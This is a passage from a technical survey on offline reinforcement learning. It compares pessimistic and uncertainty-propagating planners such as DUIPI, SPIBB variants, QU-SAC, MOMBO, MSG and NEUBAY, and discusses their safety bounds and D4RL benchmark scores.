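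$$V(s)\leftarrow\max_a\operatorname{VaR}_\alpha\Bigl[\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\bigl(R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here, value at risk (VaR) is the level that the bracketed quantity reaches or exceeds with probability at least 1 − α when the transition probabilities *p̃* vary over their posterior. The algorithm samples models, computes the bracket for each, and takes the α-percentile, without constructing an ambiguity set. The update is a contraction, so repeating it leads to a single answer. No one has proved this for the joint iteration.

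To obtain the guarantee for a policy that takes one action per state, we set α to δ/|S|. The final values are fixed given the log, so in each state the true model's update falls below the percentile with posterior probability at most δ/|S|. By the union bound, the probability that this happens in at least one state is at most δ. If it happens in no state, the computed values are lower bounds everywhere, by the argument about *D*.

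The union bound here covers the states but not all the actions, because only the policy's own action in each state matters. On the small river with δ = 0.05, a normal posterior would require 2.88 standard deviations instead of 3.35. The paper's proposition covers every policy, but its proof treats only deterministic ones. A randomised policy would also need a union bound over its actions.

The guarantee is stated as a posterior probability, so if the prior is right, it still holds when the policy is chosen using the logged data. It holds for each policy separately, whereas the robust guarantee holds for all policies at once, which is why the percentile can be less conservative. The method also assumes that the rewards are known.

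If the posterior is normal, the percentile equals the average minus a fixed number of standard deviations, so the operator subtracts a penalty in every update. The standard deviation includes the covariances between the transition probabilities of one action, which DUIPI drops. But each standard deviation covers only a single step, so the penalties add up along the path, as they did for the ten machines. Lobo and colleagues name the neglect of correlations across states and actions as their method's main limitation. They also show that the gap between their lower bound and the best possible percentile shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, though the constant contains 1/(1 − γ).

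In their experiments, they drew plausible models from a posterior, planned on some of them and measured the policy's 5th-percentile return on others.

| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk operator | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |
| Robust, posterior sets | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |
| Robust, posterior sets with optimised shape | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
| Robust, sets from Hoeffding's inequality | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |
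| Soft-robust, no guarantee | 61.8 | 461 | −6,933 |

The operator beat every robust MDP in the table, though only narrowly in two cases against the optimised sets. The sets from Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't use a prior, were so large that the inventory policy earned nothing, the same as never ordering stock. The soft-robust method, which targets the average return over the plausible models, did slightly better than the operator on inventory. At a 30 per cent failure probability, it also did better on RiverSwim and the pest problem, so the operator's proved bound comes with some loss of performance when the user wants only mild caution. The planning and test models came from the same posterior, so these results can't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

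### A test of the bounds on Wet-Chicken

In 2022, Scholl and colleagues tested whether any of these guarantees are useful in practice. They ran DUIPI and two provably safe variants of SPIBB on the 5-by-5 river, with settings meant to make each bound hold in at least 99 per cent of runs. For DUIPI they set ξ to 2.33, although 0.5 had given the best performance. The behaviour policy chose a random action 20 per cent of the time and had a value of 29.5.

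The original SPIBB was excluded before the test began. Its theorem bounds how much worse the new policy can perform than the behaviour policy, and the bound depends on how many visits a state-action pair needs before SPIBB may change the policy there. To keep the possible loss to 8, Scholl and colleagues calculated a threshold of 1,832,114 visits per pair, but their formula gives that figure for a failure probability of 95 per cent. For the 5 per cent they intended, it gives about 2.07 million. With either threshold, a log would need more than 200 million steps to reach it for every pair in a problem with 25 states, and with less data SPIBB returns the behaviour policy.

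The rival that remained was Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, their own corrected version of Soft-SPIBB. It keeps Soft-SPIBB's uncertainty-weighted budget for changing the policy in each state, here called ε. It also requires the new policy to look at least as good as the behaviour policy in every state, judged by the average returns in the log. These two conditions lead to a short proof. The difference in value between two policies is a sum over states, in which each state contributes its discounted visits times the advantage of the new action probabilities there. The second condition makes the estimated advantage non-negative. The budget ensures that estimation errors can lower it by at most ε*G*_max, where *G*_max is the largest possible size of a return. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so with probability 1 − δ the loss is at most

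$$\frac{\varepsilon\,G_{\max}}{1-\gamma}=\frac{0.01\times40}{0.05}=8$$

The bound is therefore 29.5 − 8 = 21.5, regardless of the size of the log. Scholl and colleagues measured uncertainty either with Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the number of observations, or with a bound by Maurer and Pontil, which also uses the variance of the logged returns. The table gives the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs.

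| Steps in the log | Rival, Hoeffding | Rival, Maurer and Pontil | Rival's bound | DUIPI | DUIPI's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

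With a million steps, DUIPI's worst runs averaged 38.0, 0.4 above its bound. The better version of the robust method reached 35.4, almost 14 above its bound. Halving ε raised the robust method's bound to 25.5 but cut its performance to 33.2. A company that had to rely on the bound alone would prefer DUIPI because its bound is higher.

With logs of up to 50,000 steps, DUIPI only reproduced the behaviour policy without its random actions. At a nominal confidence level of 99.9 per cent, it did the same with every log below 500,000 steps, and at 500,000 steps the 1%-CVaR fell from 37.7 to 35.4.

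### Why a perfect record doesn't prove the bound

DUIPI's bound held in all 10,000 runs. If the 99 per cent confidence level had been accurate, about 100 runs should have fallen below the bound. Scholl and colleagues conclude that the bounds may be too loose, which means DUIPI probably overestimated the uncertainty here.

A likely reason is that Wet-Chicken has no negative rewards, which inflates DUIPI's standard deviations. This can more than offset the uncertainty DUIPI leaves out when the canoe returns to the same squares. If each reward were two units lower, every policy would keep its rank and the log would contain the same information, but DUIPI's standard deviations would shrink. We can't tell from the experiment how many bounds would still have held.

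The smaller logs hardly tested the bound, because DUIPI stayed with a policy worth almost 30 and put the bound a few units below that. When it chose a much better policy, it had half a million observations, and the linear approximation and the normal distribution are most accurate with that much data. A company would worry about a policy that departs from the old one based on only a few observations, but DUIPI did not choose such a policy with ξ = 2.33.

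All 10,000 logs also came from the same river and the same behaviour policy. Seeing no failures in that many runs is strong evidence that the failure rate in this setting is below about 0.03 per cent. It is no evidence about a system with long loops and rewards near zero, or one like the Trap maze, where the log can miss the only dangerous event. The looping state is a counterexample, which is enough to refute a general guarantee.

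The competing method's theorem applies to any finite MDP, but it also depends on its assumptions. The 2019 safety proof for the original Soft-SPIBB assumed that the uncertainty of the next state-action pair is, on average, less than 1/γ times that of the current one, where γ is the discount factor. Scholl and colleagues refuted this with an example in which a state's only action leads to one of *n* final states with equal probability. Each final state receives on average one *n*th of the visits. Since uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of visits, it is on average at least √*n* times as large in the final states. With a discount factor above 0.71, two final states are enough to break the assumption. In the random problems they tested, they found no case where the assumption held with a discount factor above 0.6.

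Their replacement theorem requires the logged returns used for each state-action pair to be independent. Wet-Chicken never ends, so two returns that start a few steps apart in the same log share most of their rewards. The theorem's bound held every time in the Wet-Chicken experiment, but strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover that experiment, because the returns aren't independent.

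## Uncertainty propagation with neural networks

The methods so far rely on counts, so the log has to contain the same state-action pairs repeatedly. A walking robot's state consists of joint angles and speeds, and the exact same combination almost never occurs twice. Schneegass and colleagues divided each turbine variable into intervals, but dividing each of a robot's 17 state variables into five intervals would produce about 760 billion states.

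Researchers train a neural network to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. The network generalises from similar situations in the log, so it also makes predictions for actions that nobody tried. Counting how often an action appears in the log doesn't show how reliable these predictions are. The network can output a variance with each prediction, but this mainly describes the environment's randomness. To estimate model uncertainty, researchers usually train an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights. The networks tend to agree where the log contains plenty of data and to disagree elsewhere.

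Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, combine the two sources of uncertainty by adding the average of the networks' predicted variances to the variance of their mean predictions. If each network predicts a variance of 0.04 and their means have a variance of 0.09, the total variance is 0.13, and only the 0.09 measures model uncertainty.

Most experiments with these methods use D4RL, a public collection of logged datasets. Its locomotion benchmark has twelve datasets, four for each of three simulated robots (halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d). The behaviour in the datasets ranges from random movements to a mixture of mediocre and expert behaviour. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert one.

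### A network that learns the variance

Luis and colleagues adapted their variance recursion to continuous states in an algorithm called Q-Uncertainty Soft Actor-Critic (QU-SAC). It trains an ensemble of transition models on the log, simulates short runs in each, and trains a separate value network, or critic, on each model's runs. Another network, the U-net, learns a variance from the update

$$U(s,a)\leftarrow\gamma^2\,\hat w(s,a)+\gamma^2\,U(s',a')$$

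where ŵ is the local uncertainty. A policy network then learns to choose actions with a high average value across the critics minus a multiple of √U.

ŵ is meant to measure how much the average value of the next state varies between models, but Luis and colleagues found that it was often tiny, around 0.001. If the critics' average is nearly flat around a state, models that predict different next states still give almost the same average value, even when the critics disagree widely. The researchers therefore replaced ŵ with the variance of the critics' estimates for (*s*,*a*).

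The critics' variance already includes uncertainty about all future steps, so adding it again at every step counts the same uncertainty many times. If the critics' standard deviation is σ everywhere and γ = 0.99, the U-net's variance converges to γ²σ²/(1 − γ²), or about 49σ², which makes its standard deviation about seven times that of the critics. Luis and colleagues call the result an upper bound. The caution weight is no longer a literal number of standard deviations, and the user has to tune it.

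On the twelve D4RL datasets, QU-SAC averaged 70.2. MOPO, which subtracts a multiple of the model's one-step uncertainty from each simulated reward, averaged 66.8 in the same code. CBOP, which weights value estimates by their uncertainty, had reached 79.3. Many offline methods also train several critics and use the lowest estimate as extra protection against overestimation. QU-SAC scored 70.4 without taking the lowest estimate, so the learned variance provided enough caution on its own.

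### Passing a distribution through the value network

A model that predicts a distribution over next states also implies a distribution over their values. MOBILE, a method from 2023, estimates the spread of these values by drawing ten next states and running each through the value network. In *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Akgül, Haußmann and Kandemir (2024) argue that the noise from this sampling slows learning. Their algorithm, MOMBO, instead calculates the mean and variance through the network layer by layer, a technique called moment matching.

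A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight θᵢ and adds a constant *b*. If the inputs have means μᵢ and variances σᵢ², MOMBO gives the output

$$\mu=b+\sum_i\theta_i\mu_i,\qquad \sigma^2=\sum_i\theta_i^2\sigma_i^2$$

The next step is usually a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a normally distributed input, the mean and variance after the ReLU have exact formulas. With α = μ/σ, and with φ and Φ as the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution,

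$$\tilde\mu=\mu\,\Phi(\alpha)+\sigma\,\varphi(\alpha),\qquad \tilde\sigma^2=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi(\alpha)+\mu\sigma\,\varphi(\alpha)-\tilde\mu^2$$

For example, take two inputs with means of 1 and −0.75, each with a variance of 1, and weights of 0.6 and 0.8. The linear unit's output has a mean of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. After the ReLU, the mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation 0.58. The true output is zero half the time, but MOMBO treats it as normally distributed before passing it on. That normal distribution assigns a 25 per cent probability to negative numbers, which a ReLU can't produce.

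The variance formula for the linear unit is the rule for combining errors without its covariance terms, so it assumes that the errors in the inputs are independent. Units in the same layer share their inputs, which makes their errors correlated. If a hundred units all have the same uncertain value and the next layer averages them, the true variance is unchanged, but the formula divides it by 100. If the next layer subtracts one of these units from another, the true variance is zero, but the formula gives twice the variance of a single unit. Akgül and colleagues dropped the covariances because the computation needed to keep them grows with the square of the number of units, and they saw no matching benefit in earlier attempts.

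Sharma and Precup avoid this approximation by building the value function from bell-shaped curves, whose average under a normal distribution has an exact formula that includes the full covariance. But their method calculates an average value without subtracting a penalty, and they designed it for agents that can still collect data.

MOMBO propagates variance through the layers of a network but not from one time step to the next. Each Bellman update subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, so the penalties add up along the path, as they do in pessimistic value iteration. The predicted variance also includes the environment's randomness, so in a noisy environment part of the penalty would remain even with unlimited data.

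On D4RL, MOMBO averaged 79.5, almost the same as MOBILE's 79.8. It learned faster, with an average score throughout training of 70.5, compared with MOBILE's 67.7. In another test, 1 per cent of the data came from a better policy and the rest from a random one. All methods used the same fixed penalty weight, which is closer to the situation of a user who can't tune the weight on the real system. MOMBO scored 37.0, MOBILE 32.4 and MOPO 27.9.

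### Shared and independent targets

Several critics can estimate the value of the same policy, each trained toward a target equal to the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Many algorithms train every critic on one shared pessimistic target, such as the critics' mean minus their standard deviation. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that a shared pessimistic target can make the final estimates optimistic.

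Lowering a network's value estimates at some points can raise them at others because of how networks generalise. Suppose a straight line passes through two known values, at positions 1 and 2. Its prediction at position 3 is twice the second value minus the first, so if pessimism lowers the first value by 3 and the second by 1, the prediction rises by 1. This can't happen in a table, where a Bellman update averages the next values using probabilities, which are never negative. The proof that penalties in every update give a lower bound depends on these weights being non-negative, so it doesn't carry over to networks.

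The remedy is to train each critic on a target computed from its own estimate of the next value, and to subtract the standard deviation only when choosing actions. In the example, each critic then fits its own line. If the errors at positions 1 and 2 are independent, with standard deviations of 3 and 1, the predictions at position 3 have a standard deviation of about 3.6, and subtracting this can only lower the estimate.

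Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the difference for infinitely wide networks. Let *e* be the part of a critic's random initial values that training on the log doesn't remove, and let the matrix *C* describe how strongly each logged pair influences each next pair. With B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …, the penalties are

$$\text{independent: }\sqrt{\mathbb E\bigl[(Be)^2\bigr]}\qquad\qquad\text{shared: }B\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\bigl[e^2\bigr]}$$

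The independent penalty is the square root of an average square, so it can't be negative, but the shared penalty can be because B may have negative entries. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with linear models and small random logs, and discarded those in which the updates could diverge. In 221 simulations, at least one shared penalty was negative and so acted as a bonus.

The MSG algorithm uses independent targets. It was tested on AntMaze, a D4RL task in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and receives a reward only at the goal. The table compares MSG with CQL, which lowers the values of actions that are not in the dataset, and IQL, which never evaluates such actions.

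| Maze and log | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, play | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 53.7 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

Versions of MSG with shared targets failed completely on these mazes, although their code differed by only two lines. On the locomotion logs, using 64 critics instead of 4 made no noticeable difference, and MSG sometimes needed an extra CQL-style term to keep the policy close to the log. Its caution weights were 4 or 8. If the errors were normal and the ensemble's spread accurate, a weight of 4 would mean a failure rate of about 1 in 30,000, so the weights are tuning parameters rather than confidence levels.

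"Independent" here describes how the critics are trained, and it has almost the opposite effect of the independence assumed in the DUIPI and MOMBO formulas, which discard correlations between errors. An independently trained critic keeps these correlations because its value estimates are consistent across states. If it overestimates a distant reward, it also overestimates the states that lead to it, and the ensemble's spread reflects this. MSG is therefore the neural counterpart of Hans's sampling method.

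With 64 separate critics, training ran at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. Ensembles that share most of their weights need less compute, but they were unreliable on AntMaze. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also seeks an ensemble that can supply lower confidence bounds with little compute.

### Propagating only the uncertainty that matters to a choice

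Uncertainty about the future matters less when the available actions lead to the same future. *Selective Uncertainty Propagation in Offline RL* (Krishnamurthy, Gangwani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop's search engine. If a customer's next query does not depend on the product displayed, the shop can choose the product by its immediate return.

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses product B, which earns 0 now, while product A would earn 1. Later sales are worth the same unknown amount, between 0 and 10, after either choice. A's advantage is therefore exactly 1, but comparing A's total range of 1 to 11 with B's range of 0 to 10 separately puts it anywhere between −9 and 11. Full-covariance propagation could identify the exact advantage from the correlation between the two Q-values.

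Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead measure how far an action shifts the next-state probabilities away from those under the behaviour policy:

$$\hat\Delta(s'\mid s,a)=\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,\pi_b)$$

The planner computes an optimistic value V_o and a pessimistic value V_p for each next state, and ranks actions by

$$\hat Q(s,a)-b(s,a)-\sum_{s'}\bigl|\hat\Delta(s'\mid s,a)\bigr|\,\bigl[V_o(s')-V_p(s')\bigr]$$

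where *b* is a penalty for uncertainty about the current step. If product A moved 10 per cent of customers from one kind of query to another, and the value of each kind were uncertain by 10, the last term would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. With no shift, it is zero.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this on a small problem with two chains of states. In the better chain, one action gives the highest immediate reward but moves the agent to the worse chain, and the behaviour policy took it 80 per cent of the time. The selective planner initially did worse than pessimistic value iteration, because it favours staying close to the behaviour policy's next states, but surpassed it as the log grew. The two performed similarly on a grid world, where most actions change the next state. Both experiments used tables, so the method's performance with neural networks is still unknown.

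### Which guarantees survive

The most general guarantee for pessimistic value iteration applies to neural networks as well as tables. If the penalty covers the error of every Bellman update with probability 1 − δ, the policy's loss compared with the best policy is at most twice the penalties that the best policy would collect. Akgül and colleagues found that, in test episodes on the twelve D4RL logs, MOMBO's penalty covered the error in 16 to 74 per cent of cases. Its average was 41 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for MOBILE and 6 per cent for MOPO. All three can learn good policies, but the theorem doesn't explain why, because their penalties often fail to cover the error.

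Akgül and colleagues also proved a bound for moment matching that always holds, but it is too loose to be useful. For a two-layer network and episodes of length *H*, the bound is 2*H* times the size of the last layer's weights times the moment-matching error. With 1,000 steps and a weight size of 100, this is 200,000 times the error. On halfcheetah, a policy can lose at most about 1,170 in discounted reward, so the bound is informative only if the error is below 0.006. The bound also has no term for errors in the learned transition model.

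The theorem of Luis and colleagues requires a finite MDP without revisits, and even in such an MDP, QU-SAC departs from the theorem by replacing its local term. MSG's independent targets ensure that the penalty never becomes a bonus, but the critics' average can still be too high. If the critics differ only in their initial weights, they can all learn the same lucky reward and agree on it. In the ten-step log of the three-state system, for instance, every critic would fit the single winning gamble in state 2.

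Bootstrapping, which trains each network on a random resample of the log, adds some of the missing variation. About 35 per cent of resamples of that log would omit the gamble, but in all the others it would still win every time. Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) proved in *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that bootstrapping gives correct confidence intervals for a policy's value if the log is large enough and covers the relevant states and actions. They add that these conditions often fail in practice.

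The selective method's confidence interval also remains valid if someone supplies valid bounds on the rewards, the shifts and the later values, but current networks can't provide these bounds reliably. The interval can be wide. With values of up to 10, a 95 per cent confidence level and 10,000 held-out episodes, one term alone adds 0.9 on each side.

### Standing among current offline methods

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) collected scores for many recent methods on the twelve locomotion datasets. The table also includes the average scores reported in the QU-SAC and MOMBO papers.

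| Method | Approach | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| VIPO | Conservative, with a learned model | 83.6 |
| NEUBAY | No penalty, with a learned model | 80.1 |
| MOBILE | Penalty on the sampled spread of next values | 80.0 |
| MOMBO | Penalty from moment matching | 79.5 |
| CBOP | Value estimates weighted by uncertainty | 79.3 |
| EDAC | Ensemble of critics, without a model | 76.0 |
| MOPO | One-step penalty | 70.3 |
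| QU-SAC | Learned variance of the value | 70.2 |
| CQL | Lower values for actions outside the log | 61.6 |

Small gaps in this table mean little, because published averages for MOPO alone range from 49.4 to 70.3, depending on who ran it and how. Still, the method closest to the original idea of propagating a value's variance over time scores about 13 points below the top method, and also below a method that penalizes the next step's values.

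Newer work mostly uses uncertainty in simpler ways. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a different kind of transition model with an uncertainty penalty and reports better results than MOBILE, but doesn't include a comparison with VIPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to real robots. *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the degree of pessimism during training because a fixed degree can be excessive.

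In *Beyond Static Datasets*, Agand and Chen (2026) use uncertainty mainly to discard unreliable simulated data. On random logs, their method averaged 23.0, compared with 18.7 for the same kind of learner without simulated data. But they trained their model on a mixture of D4RL logs, including expert ones, so it had information that a user with a single random log wouldn't have. On expert logs, the method scored slightly lower than the learner without simulated data, 102.4 against 106.1.

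### Learning without a penalty

NEUBAY, the algorithm by Ni and colleagues, maximises the average return over an ensemble of 100 models without subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. Its policy can use the episode's history to infer which model fits the real system and adapt. To limit overestimation, NEUBAY simulates long runs, often of 64 to 512 steps. With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate at the end of a run has a weight of 0.95 in the target after five steps, but less than 0.01 after 500.

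Ni and colleagues also added penalties of different sizes for the ensemble's disagreement. The table gives average scores, excluding the AntMaze and Adroit tasks on which NEUBAY scored zero. NeoRL's logs are narrower than D4RL's, and Adroit involves a robotic hand.

| Penalty weight | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
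| Adroit | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

A small penalty made almost no difference on D4RL locomotion, and a large one reduced performance on every benchmark. Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty, which biases the comparison in its favour. These results are also averages, and the effect varied widely between datasets. On the medium hopper dataset, adding a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8.

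NEUBAY still depends on uncertainty estimates, since it ends a simulated run when its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the dataset. With a much stricter limit, which kept the runs short, its D4RL average fell to 22.5. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with narrow coverage. Across all AntMaze tasks, it averaged 28.8, while the best model-based method reached 64.9.

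These scores are averages, whereas cautious planning is also meant to prevent bad runs. On the medium walker2d log, NEUBAY had the highest average, 106.4, but its standard deviation over six training runs was 23.0. VIPO averaged 93.1 with a standard deviation of 1.8. NEUBAY may also try unfamiliar actions after deployment to learn which model is right, and the operator of a gas turbine might not allow that.

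The scores also depend on tuning that such an operator couldn't do, because Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each log by running the resulting policies in the true environment. They describe this as common practice, including for the methods they compare against.
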